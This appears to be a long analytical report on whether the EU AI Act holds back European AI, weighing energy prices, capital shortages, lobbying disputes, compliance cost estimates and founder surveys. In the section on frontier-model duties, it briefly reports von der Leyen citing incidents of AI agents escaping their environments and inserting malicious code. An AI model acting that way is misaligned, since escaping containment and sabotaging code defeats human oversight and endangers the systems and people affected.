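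Draghi's report put electricity prices for EU companies at two to three times American ones in 2024. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so every extra €50 per megawatt-hour adds about €44 million to its annual bill. That is a serious disadvantage for a company that rents out computing on thin margins, but it matters less in deciding whether to build at all, because the chips for a site of that size cost billions. Prices also vary a great deal within Europe. Power is cheap in France and Scandinavia, and a developer can build there while staying in the EU and under its AI rules, as long as the grid has room. Data centres used 2.7% of the EU's electricity when Csernatoni wrote, and forecasters expected their consumption to rise by 28% by 2030.

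### Demand, and Fouquet's account in June

In June 2026, a month after his remarks to Politico, Fouquet gave Bloomberg a fuller explanation of why Europe lags in AI. Zafar (2026), in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, reports his estimate that the United States buys 80% of the world's advanced chips, while Europe, China and everyone else share the rest. American companies install some of their chips abroad, but purchases give a rough idea of who owns the world's AI computing capacity.

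Fouquet, whose company sells machines to chip factories, thought Europe should build such factories last. He wanted it to begin with industrial projects that use AI, then move on to AI products and chip design. If Europe had a factory making the most advanced chips today, he said, most of the output would probably go to the United States, because too few companies in Europe would buy it. He considered Europe's large, mature market its main strength, but saw "a lot of holes" between that market and ASML.

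This can fit his complaint about the rules. The first step in his sequence is for European industry to use more AI, and the AI Act regulates some of those uses, including AI safety components in machinery. If a manufacturer drops an AI feature because of the paperwork, an AI supplier sells less and orders fewer chips. Fouquet also told Bloomberg that governments should help industry with "regulation or lack of regulation in some cases".

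But it weakens the stronger claim that the rules are the main thing holding Europe back. Most of the gaps Fouquet described are missing companies: chip designers, large cloud providers and customers with enough money to order hundreds of thousands of chips. The AI Act places few duties on any of them. If lawmakers had repealed it in June, the American share of chip purchases would still have been about 80% in July.

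The evidence on demand also fits poorly with Fouquet's claim. Draghi's report found that only 11% of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030, but use has grown since. In the surveys behind Stanford HAI's report, Europe and China had the fastest growth in 2025 in the share of organisations using AI. The United States buys the most chips but came only 24th in the share of its population using generative AI, at 28.3%. Its companies buy chips to serve customers worldwide, including Europeans.

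More use of AI in Europe could therefore mean more chips in Texas. Fouquet's sequence works only if Europeans buy from European suppliers, and lighter rules would not make them do so. Lighter rules would make American chatbots easier to sell in Europe, as well as French ones.

### The November 2026 call for money

On 18 November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists from all 27 member states asked the EU to set aside money for AI in its 2028 to 2034 budget, which was already being negotiated. They included the neural-network researcher and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, the Nobel laureate in economics Philippe Aghion, and the heads of ElevenLabs (voice AI), Lovable (coding tools) and DeepL (translation). The signatories warned in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) that anything left out of the budget would not exist before 2035.

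They named no sum but wanted an amount "visible from Washington and Beijing" and large enough to attract several times as much private money. They also asked governments to steer pension and insurance savings into funds for growing companies and to act as "anchor customers" (large, dependable early buyers) for European technology. They wanted the EU to direct its existing IT spending towards European AI providers until the new budget starts. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) also lists independent research institutes among the demands.

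The signatories seem to support only in part the view that money is the main obstacle. They describe Europe as competing with "a fraction of the capital" of its rivals, but the first of their five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation". They want further binding cuts to the digital rulebook, and they list "freedom from stifling regulation" among the conditions that would persuade founders to start companies in Europe. In 2025, Lovable was also among the start-ups that called for a pause to the AI Act.

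Some signatories would benefit from the spending. Octave Klaba, for example, founded OVHcloud, a French cloud provider that would be an obvious candidate for public contracts. Still, it is informative that people who build AI companies ask for lighter rules as well as money. Similarly, Airbus backed a call in March 2025 for investment in European digital infrastructure, and its chief executive signed the "Stop the Clock" letter four months later.

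### How rules and capital interact

Defenders of Fouquet's position can reasonably reply that investors consider legal risk when they value a company, so the rules may have caused some of the shortage of capital.

Suppose an investor thinks a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of being worth €300 million in five years, and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value in five years is €30 million, which is worth about €9.8 million today if the investor wants a return of 25% a year, as venture investors want high returns. If the investor expects a conformity assessment to delay everything by a year, today's value falls by a fifth to €7.9 million, even if the company pays nothing in legal fees. An American rival that starts with customers at home loses less from such a delay.

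Csernatoni, who thinks the main obstacles lie elsewhere, concedes that Europe's reputation for stringent rules, "whether justified or not", deters entrepreneurs and venture capitalists, and that some start-ups choose safer projects or move. Amending the law might therefore do little for investment unless investors hear about the change and believe it will last.

Capital also affects how much the rules burden a company, because a well-funded company can more easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance. More late-stage funding would therefore make the same law less harmful, and so would a single market. Because the effect of changing the rules depends on how much capital is available, and vice versa, nobody can sensibly attribute, say, 30% of the gap to rules and 70% to capital.

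### Evidence that would separate the causes

Comparing funding rounds by size should help show whether lighter rules would do much on their own. If the main problem is a shortage of large funds, AI should get a normal share of Europe's small rounds and a low share of its large ones. If investors are worried about the AI Act, the share should be low in both, and lowest for products the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring software. The number of deals gives a first hint. In AI World's *AI investment in the west* (2026), the share of funding rounds with an AI label peaked at about 7% around 2019 in both the EU and the United States and then declined in both. An effect peculiar to Europe should have made the two shares diverge. However, the data stop in 2024, and labels are a crude guide to what companies do.

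Britain is another useful comparison because it has many of Europe's problems with scale and energy but is outside the AI Act. According to the OECD, British AI companies raised almost as much venture capital in 2025 as those in the whole EU, which has more than six times Britain's population. Euronews' *Which European countries are winning the tech funding race?* (2026) puts Britain's share of all European technology funding at almost half. These figures alone prove little, because London had a large venture capital industry long before the Act, three deals made up about half of Britain's 2025 total, and British companies must follow the Act when they sell in the EU. The evidence would be stronger if Britain's share had risen since 2021, when the Commission proposed the law, and had risen more for AI than for other software.

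The postponement of the high-risk duties in July 2026 is a third test, because it eased the law without adding late-stage capital. If the law was holding investors back, start-ups with high-risk products should now be raising more money relative to other AI start-ups. *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports a strong third quarter, but AI investment was booming in the United States too, and a total for all AI companies cannot show whether the postponement helped. The new EU budget will offer the opposite test from 2028 if it brings in more capital while the rules stay much the same.

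## The case for keeping the rules

In April 2026, a month before Fouquet spoke to Politico, Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, said at a conference in San Francisco that he would not call regulation "the enemy of innovation". According to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, he argued that guardrails build trust and that one European law gives companies more certainty than America's mix of state laws. He conceded that Europe can be slow and inflexible and has to learn from the United States about innovation.

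People who want to keep the AI Act have different reasons, and not all of them contradict Fouquet. Those who defend it on economic grounds disagree with him because they think the rules help European AI by giving it a single market, more willing buyers or foreign laws that match the EU's. But someone who cares mainly about safety or individual rights can accept that the Act slows development and still want to keep it.

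### Protecting people from automated decisions

The high-risk duties exist mainly to protect people who never chose the software, such as a job applicant whom a ranking tool puts near the bottom. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue that biased and unaccountable systems have already done enough damage to justify binding rules. Two of the paper's four authors work for Adevinta, a classified-advertising company, so this view has some support inside industry.

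One of their examples is SyRI, a system the Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud. In 2020 a court ruled that it violated human rights because it was opaque and disproportionately targeted poor communities. Eguiluz and colleagues mistakenly say the case led to the Dutch government's resignation. The government resigned in January 2021 over a different scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

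Europeans had some protection before the AI Act, since the court stopped SyRI under existing human rights law. But campaign groups had to sue, and by then the authorities had already used the system. A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position, because she may not know that software was involved. The Act requires checks before such software goes on sale, and it lets people complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

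The cost of compliance per person protected depends on how many people a system affects. Suppose compliance costs the maker of a hiring tool €200,000. That is €1 per applicant if the tool ranks 200,000 people, but €100 if it ranks 2,000. The Act lets companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover below €2 million run a simpler quality management system. But company size is a rough guide to harm, because a company that small can write software that ranks half a country's applicants.

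Eguiluz and colleagues also answer the chief executives' wish for Europe to stop regulating "ahead of innovation", using a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a welfare office that has laid off its caseworkers cannot easily switch off the algorithm that replaced them.

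The dilemma also affects lawmakers who act early. The Commission had already drafted the Act when ChatGPT appeared. Eguiluz and colleagues think the Act can adapt, partly through "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision. The company pays no fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith. Spain has already opened a sandbox for high-risk systems. Sandboxes help the companies that get a place, but they would not have helped the Commission foresee general-purpose models in 2021.

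Their historical comparisons are less convincing. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and recent odds in the United States or the EU are about 1 in 29 million. Safety rules deserve some of the credit, but so do better engines, radar and pilot training. The comparison does show that an industry can thrive under strict rules. Airbus, whose chief executive signed the May opinion piece with Fouquet, cannot sell an airliner until regulators have approved the design. But very few new companies make airliners, and Fouquet is worried about a shortage of new companies.

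Eguiluz and colleagues also define innovation as responsible innovation. On that definition, a rule that stops a harmful product cannot reduce innovation, even if it forces companies to close. Their conclusion is therefore partly true by definition, and it does not answer Fouquet's claim, which is about companies and products.

The rights argument has the same timing problem as Fouquet's. The high-risk duties have been postponed, so nobody has yet seen whether an authority enforcing them would catch a biased hiring tool.

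### Duties on developers of the most capable models

Von der Leyen made the safety argument in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she warned of AI-assisted hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves. She cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

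Her pledges were modest. As listed in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), they were:

- to bring together the main frontier labs, which build the most advanced models, and discuss how Europe can support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier";
- to keep working with like-minded countries on evaluating models and on early warning;
- to present initiatives in November for industrial AI in fields such as health, transport and advanced manufacturing.

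None of these would place a new legal duty on frontier developers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, noted how direct she had been about the dangers, but thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for a system that nobody can show to be under human control. Under the Act, developers largely test their own models. Someone persuaded by the safety argument may therefore want stricter rules for these models than the ones Fouquet criticises.

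The speech drew a mixed response from members of the European Parliament. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics noted that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe. That limits the EU's influence over how they train models, but the EU can still set conditions for selling them in Europe. It also means that the duties for the most capable models place very little burden on European founders, with Mistral the main exception. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model does not normally take on these duties.

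It is harder to say whether the duties make models safer. They had applied to new models for a year when von der Leyen spoke, and they evidently do not prevent every incident of the kind she described. But the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, so they have been backed by fines for only a short time.

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, gave supporters of safety rules a reason to care about European AI development too. She said frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. If strict rules did drive model developers out of Europe, the EU might have fewer people able to check compliance. Von der Leyen seemed less worried. She said Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the greatest value from it, whereas a year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence.

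### One law in place of 27

"We have one AI Act for 450 million people," Brunner said, making the single-market argument. The United States has 340 million people and no comparable federal law, and its states have been writing their own. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology*, a January 2026 paper from the Spanish think tank Funcas, also argues that prompt implementation would give European start-ups a stable home market in which to grow before foreign competitors had fully adapted to European standards.

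The saving depends on what would have happened without the Act. Suppose every member state had its own AI law and a company spent €20,000 on legal advice for each one. Advice for all 27 would cost €540,000, so a single law that cost €100,000 to understand would save the company €440,000. A company that sells only in France and Belgium would have spent €40,000, so the single law would cost it €60,000 more. The argument is therefore strongest for companies that want to sell across Europe. It is weaker if many of the 27 governments would never have passed an AI law, though Brunner's American example suggests that some would have.

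A single law also gives less certainty when its technical standards are late. A company with customers in Lyon and Munich knows it must test its hiring software for accuracy in both cities, but without a standard it does not know which test will satisfy the authorities. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, but they were still late.

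Even with finished standards, 27 sets of national authorities would still apply most of the rules, which was Weber of Mirakl's complaint. Brunner's argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces the rules for them. A developer such as Mistral deals with one regulator for the whole EU, while a maker of hiring software may deal with several.

Funcas opposed the postponement. It accepted that more time for standards would probably improve legal certainty, but concluded that the delay would probably create uncertainty for companies. Both can be true, because a company that has not started preparing gains from waiting for a clear standard, while one that has already hired staff for August 2026 no longer knows whether to trust the next date. Funcas' hope that European start-ups would adapt before their foreign competitors is more doubtful, since Google and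 Microsoft can assign far more lawyers to compliance than a start-up can.

### Trust as a reason to buy

Eguiluz and colleagues quote Lucilla Sioli, the head of the Commission's AI Office: "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation." Brunner and von der Leyen have said similar things. If they are right, some customers are not buying AI products because they do not trust them, and the rules would bring those customers into the market.

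The rules could plausibly help companies that make good AI tools. A hospital cannot easily tell a good diagnostic tool from a bad one, because it cannot see the training data and has too few patients to measure rare errors. If it expects many of the tools on sale to be poor, it will pay little for any of them, and the companies that spent money on quality will suffer most. A reliable outside check solves this. If twenty hospitals each spent €30,000 testing the same tool, they would spend €600,000 in total, while one assessment they all trusted might cost €200,000.

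Hospitals still have to believe that a product meets the rules. Outside bodies check high-risk medical devices, but makers of hiring or credit software assess their own products. An employer who distrusts a supplier's sales brochure may not trust its declaration of conformity much more. The threat of a fine for a false declaration makes it more credible if authorities have the staff to check.

Eguiluz and colleagues offer analogies from other fields as evidence, but no figures on whether buyers adopt more AI when the law regulates it. They cite research that found companies following the GDPR often improved their reputation and risk management. They also credit the GDPR with spurring privacy technologies such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual. Researchers introduced that method in 2006, a decade before the EU adopted the GDPR.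 The law may have increased demand for it, which would still support the idea that regulation can create a market for safer technology.

The fast growth in European organisations' use of AI in 2025 does not settle whether the rules encourage adoption either. The high-risk duties were not yet in force, so buyers were not holding off in large numbers until they were. The law's existence may have reassured some buyers, but use also grew fast in China, which suggests other causes. A better test would be to compare sales of regulated and unregulated AI products before and after the duties begin, and to check whether cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks respond more than others.

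### Influence on rules abroad

Funcas thinks one of Europe's main strengths in digital policy is the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the standard elsewhere. Companies may find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest rules than to build two, or other governments may copy the law. Either way, European companies benefit because they already comply with rules their foreign competitors now have to meet.

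Brunner said he was "flattered" that California's SB 53, a law on frontier models passed in September 2025, resembles the AI Act. The two laws are similar, but only in their rules for developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 has nothing like the Act's duties for hiring or credit software. Californian lawmakers also had their own reasons to act, since several of the leading developers are based in their state. The example is better evidence for the influence of the Act's frontier safety rules than for that of its high-risk rules.

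The US federal government has moved in the other direction. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the previous president's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and in December 2025 it accused the EU of discriminating against American service providers. If no other country follows the EU's lead, European companies carry a burden at home that their competitors avoid in other markets.

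Funcas argued that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a rule-setter. That seems right, but a foreign government deciding whether to copy the Act would probably care more about how it works in practice. An orderly start in 2027 with finished standards could be more persuasive than a confused one in 2026. Even Funcas did not claim that the Act alone would make Europe competitive. It wrote that Europe's core challenge is "not a lack of regulation, but a lack of scale".

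### The dispute over corporate access

Some defenders of the rules object to how the Commission deals with opponents of regulation. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, said von der Leyen praised guardrails in September while the Commission was working with the technology industry to remove them. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied the phrase "pace the frontier" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic.

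The sharpest dispute is over Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, whom the Commission appointed special envoy for industrial AI in early June 2026. Siemens is one of the European Tech Creators. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, notes that the appointment came weeks after Siemens helped roll back the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes an unpaid advisory role that lasts until 31 March 2027. Snabe is to write a report on industrial AI and advise on data centres, chips and AI software. He is also to help ensure "coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework", a phrase broad enough to cover the AI Act.

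Forty-one centre-left MEPs asked the Commission to publish his mandate, his declaration of interests and its assessment of possible conflicts. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, led the question. They argued that the interests of one established company are not those of start-ups, workers and consumers (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). This matters for Fouquet's warning about entrepreneurs because a founder with ten employees may need different changes to the law from those Siemens wants.

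On 10 June Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, The Good Lobby and Transparency International EU asked the Commission to revoke the AI envoy's appointment. They said his conflict of interest "cannot be mitigated" (The Good Lobby, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*, 2026). They objected to his ties to Siemens and to his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. Corporate Europe Observatory says he also owns stock in C3.ai, an American AI company.

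When the European Commission announced Snabe's appointment as envoy, it said it had already checked for conflicts of interest and found none. Snabe suspended his roles at C3.ai and Google Cloud, but Cuomo (2026) reports that he can remain chairman of Siemens as long as he attends fewer board meetings. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the envoy was there for "the other side", meaning innovation. This answers the charge that the Commission is abandoning the law, but does not explain why the chairman of a company with a large stake in the outcome should advise on it.

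The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September. According to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), the Ombudsman began by asking the Commission to reply to the four groups' letter, which it had not answered. Opening an inquiry does not mean the Ombudsman has found that Snabe has a conflict of interest.

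Campaigners have made similar complaints about the detailed rules under the Act. In June 2025, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two groups were taking the Commission to the Ombudsman over consultancies that helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory also complained about how CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies, write the technical standards. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make that process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Much of what a provider has to do in practice depends on the standards, so a company that helps write them can gain as much as one that gets the law amended.

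Fouquet defended Snabe in June, telling reporters that von der Leyen had "asked someone from the industry to come and help" and complaining that all Snabe got in return was an accusation. The Next Web also quotes Guillaume Faury of Airbus, who said that if the companies' meetings with her were lobbying, it was lobbying "for successful Europe". The Commission does need advice from people who have run large technology businesses, and Snabe may well have taken the job to be useful. He could still have a conflict of interest, because that depends on what someone stands to gain. Faury assumes that what is good for the seven companies is good for Europe, which his critics dispute.

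## What the rules cost a developer

The cost of complying with the AI Act depends on what a company develops. A start-up whose software ranks job applicants, a machine maker whose AI keeps workers safe and a model developer such as Mistral must document, test and register different things. The 2024 text set out the duties of all three, and the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, eased some of them for machinery and smaller firms.

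### Hiring software

The start-up cannot escape the high-risk duties through the exemption for narrow tasks, because scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling.

The start-up's main paperwork is a technical file. It must describe what the software is for, how it works, why the developers designed it that way and where the training data came from, and include signed and dated test reports. The start-up must keep the file for ten years after the software goes on sale.

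The tests have to cover bias as well as accuracy. If the software learned from the past decisions of an employer that rarely hired women over 50, the start-up would have to look for that pattern in the data and take steps to correct it. It would also have to choose its accuracy measures before testing and tell buyers the results. Once the product is on sale, the start-up normally has 15 days to report a serious incident.

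The start-up's entry in the EU database is public and gives the product's purpose, the kind of data it uses, the countries where it is on sale and its instructions. A tool that only schedules interviews needs none of this, even if the same start-up sells it.

### A machine with a safety function

A factory press might use AI with a camera to stop when a hand comes too close. This AI has a safety function, so it is high-risk if the law also requires an outside body to approve the press. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires that approval for some but not all safety functions that rely on machine learning. Two similar presses can therefore fall into different categories.

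The manufacturer has much the same duties as the hiring start-up, but its tests concern injuries more than discrimination. It would have to check whether the camera recognises hands in poor light, in gloves and with different skin tones. It can put the results in the technical file it already prepares for the press, and the same outside body can check both the press and its AI. It does not have to register the AI, because the database covers only systems whose use makes them high-risk.

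AI that only predicts when a bearing will wear out has no special duties, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone.

### A general-purpose model

Mistral's duties apply to the model itself, whatever its customers do with it. Mistral has to record the model's architecture, size, training method and training data, and how much computing power and energy the training took. It has to give companies that build on the model a shorter document about what the model can do and where it fails. It also has to have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' opt-outs from AI training, and publish a summary of the training material that follows a Commission template. It does not need a conformity assessment or an entry in the high-risk database.

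A developer whose model crosses the threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the extra testing and security duties. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), about ten companies worldwide build such models, and they can handle the requirements. That seems plausible for Google, but Mistral has far less revenue to spread the cost over. The Commission's 2021 cost estimates do not help assess Mistral's burden, because they did not consider general-purpose models.

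A company that builds on Mistral's model can become a model provider itself if it retrains the model heavily, which under the Commission's guidelines generally means using more than a third of the original computing power. Some of a provider's duties, such as those on copyright, require knowledge that only the original developer has. In an interview for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, BMW asked who takes on these duties after the retraining. The Act's preamble partly resolves this by limiting the new provider's duties to the changes it made.

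### The Commission's estimate

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body had to review the documentation. It calculated the cost of compliance by estimating how long each requirement would take and multiplying that time by average wages in the IT sector. It assumed an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop.

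| Requirement | Cost per system | Did the Commission count it for the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | No, because a product has to work anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the cost falls mostly on the deployer |

All five costs add up to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The Commission counted three of them, which come to about €10,800, and then subtracted roughly a third of that for work that companies would do without a law.

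These deductions are right in principle, since a compliance cost is only what a firm spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. But the size of the last deduction was based on an assumption about how companies would behave by 2025. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Commission's own quality reviewers rejected a first draft and passed the second while noting that it "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels". They still found it difficult to judge whether the fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market.

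The largest omission is the quality management system, the set of written procedures that every high-risk provider needs. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff defended leaving it out by saying that most companies making AI systems already had one and that counting it would be "misleading". The press maker probably has one, but a ten-person company selling hiring software probably doesn't.

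### The cost of a quality system

In late 2020, the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* for the European Commission. They estimated that a company with 100 employees and no quality system would spend between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and get a single product approved. Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee's salary. A company that only had to upgrade its system would spend €117,750 to €174,800 at the start.

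These figures are based largely on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who drew on his experience with medical devices. Six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey thought his numbers were the most realistic. But medical devices are among the most heavily regulated products in Europe, and approving them involves outside audits that most hiring software does not need.

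The study assumed that about half of the set-up and audit costs are the same for a company of any size. Its formula puts the first-year cost for a company with ten employees at €177,000 to €252,000. Without the outside audits and reviews, the cost falls to between €130,000 and €185,000, about two-thirds of what a company with 100 employees would pay.

The true figure could be lower, because a ten-person company might not need a full-time compliance officer or the separate information security system that the study priced at €30,000. It could also be higher, because the study left out the cost of delayed sales and valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at the workshop thought too low for AI specialists.

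A fixed cost of €200,000, for example, is 20% of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million, but about 0.0006% for ASML, which earned €32.7 billion in 2025. If the smaller company already had a quality system, it would pay less than 1% of its revenue, assuming the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 is correct. The argument that fixed costs crush start-ups depends heavily on how many of them have to build a quality system from nothing, which the 2021 estimates do not establish.

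### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the total cost to the EU vary far more than estimates of the cost to a single company. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank critical of the Act, produced the highest EU-wide estimate.

| Estimate | Cost to the EU in 2025 | AI counted |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, impact assessment | €200 million to €600 million | 5% to 15% of systems |
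| European Commission, supporting study | €1.5 billion | 10% of systems |
| Center for Data Innovation | €10.9 billion | Apparently all AI spending |

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected to how the Center had used its figures. CEPS said the Center had apparently applied the full 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems and companies already do some of the required work. The Center had also treated whole sectors, such as education, as high-risk, when only particular uses within them count. CEPS was right on both points, and the Center's total is far too high.

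CEPS had a weaker case against the Center's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product. It suggested that the Center had just added a year's running costs to the set-up costs. But the supporting study includes the same calculation, with a first-year total of €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. According to Tech Monitor, the Center meant businesses with up to 50 employees or a turnover of €10 million. The study's highest figure for 50 employees is €319,000, so the Center overstated the maximum cost by about a quarter.

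In Parliament, the German member Voss (2022) used the €400,000 figure to calculate that the rules would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. That holds for the first year at most, since the running costs of €71,400 would take about 7% of the same profit afterwards. His example company is also larger than average. The impact assessment put the average value added of a small or medium-sized company at €174,000 a year, so a typical one could not pay €400,000 at all.

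The Italian consultancy Intellera (2022) also built its estimate for small firms on the supporting study. Later figures that seem to confirm the early ones may therefore repeat the same assumptions. According to an annex published by the UK government, such studies also leave out later market effects, including higher prices for customers, the effect of uncertainty, and any gain in consumers' trust.

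The savings claimed for the 2026 amendments are hard to compare with these costs because the estimate also covers changes to data protection and cybersecurity law. The Commission promised to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 when it proposed this wider package of digital amendments in November 2025. Postponing the rules saves a company some running costs and delays its other compliance costs. A start-up that had already hired its compliance officer saves nothing. One that hires the officer 16 months later saves about €83,000 at the study's wage, but still has to pay to set up the quality system.

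### What start-ups expected in 2022

Surveys can reveal problems that an estimate of hours and wages misses, such as a hospital that will not sign a contract until its lawyers understand the Act. They can show how common these problems are only if the respondents resemble European companies in general, and founders who are annoyed by regulation are more likely to respond. To show that the Act caused a delay, a survey would also need answers from similar companies that do not have to comply with it.

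Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) estimates that 33% to 50% of start-ups' AI systems would be high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. Critics quote the 33% to 50% range more than any other figure from the survey. The German initiative appliedAI ran the survey with AI associations from six countries. In October and November 2022 they questioned 113 start-ups, about a third of which had not looked into the Act beforehand. They also questioned 15 venture capital firms.

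The Commission was guessing at the share of all AI applications that would be high-risk, while the survey asked young technology companies about their main product. Lawmakers had also not finished the text, and the final version exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. The survey is a good reason to think the Commission's range was too low for start-ups, but not to think that a third of all AI in Europe is high-risk.

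About half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow their development work. Roughly 12% said they would consider moving their AI work abroad or giving it up, though the figure in the survey's summary is 16%. About 16% expected a positive effect. The answer options were oddly worded, and start-ups that chose "neutral" were agreeing that the costs of compliance outweigh the benefits, which is a negative view.

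The question about costs was more flawed because it quoted the supporting study's figures, including the range of €193,000 to €330,050, before asking respondents to estimate their own costs. Of the 63 who answered, half gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000. People tend to stay close to a number they have just read, so these answers do not confirm the study.

The survey's most useful evidence may be its interview with a healthcare start-up that was developing software to predict dangerous pressure in patients' brains. The company expected to pay €300,000 to €400,000 for certification under medical device law and to wait about a year for an assessment. It had already dropped a tool for predicting how much blood hospitals would need, because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to give it the data. The AI Act caused neither problem, but the founders were thinking of leaving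 healthcare because they would have to deal with the Act as well.

### Delays on both sides of the Atlantic

Of these surveys, only the App Association's has a comparison group. The association is a trade group for small software companies, and Apple is among its main funders. The polling company TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 small technology firms online in the EU, Britain and the United States. Jones (2025) first reported the results for the news site Semafor in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. Nearly 60% of the European firms said regulation had delayed their products, and a third of developers said they had removed or downgraded features.

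But 44% of the American firms also reported delays from regulation, though the US has no comparable federal AI law. The gap of about 14 percentage points is a better starting point than the 60%, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the AI Act, because respondents were asked about regulation in general and the survey pooled EU firms with British ones, which the Act applies to only when they sell in the EU. One member quoted in the App Association report complained about late access to Apple's AI features, a delay that Apple had blamed on a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

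The group also claimed that delays cost the average European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of that is savings that firms supposedly missed because they got AI tools late. The calculation treats about 18% of a firm's operating expenses, or $313,000 over a year, as lost during the delay. But the same survey found that firms using AI typically cut their costs by 8.9%, and the formula never applies that rate. Applying it reduces the lost savings from a year's delay to about $28,000, and the upper estimate, which includes lost revenue, from $375,000 to about $90,000.

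### The 79% figure

In the summer of 2026 DutchBasecamp, an organisation that helps start-ups expand abroad, published a survey of 155 founders and senior managers. It launched the report with CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, as part of a CCIA campaign for simpler rules (CCIA Europe, *Tech Founders Warn EU Digital Rulebook Is Slowing Innovation at Amsterdam Event*, 2026). The main finding was that 79% of founders reported a major impact from regulation in the past year.

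CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) says the other 21% reported "no material impact". That leaves no room for founders who felt a moderate impact, so "major" seems to cover everyone who reported any material effect. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* more cautiously describes the 79% as founders who say regulatory friction has hit them.

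In DutchBasecamp's survey, 58% of founders said they had delayed entering another EU country in the past year, 45% had paused or cancelled features, and 44% had lost deals or closed them late. Nearly a quarter said they had spent more than 30% of their budgets on compliance. These effects are serious if they are at all typical, but DutchBasecamp found respondents through its own network, partner organisations and open participation, and warned that the results are not an estimate for all European start-ups.

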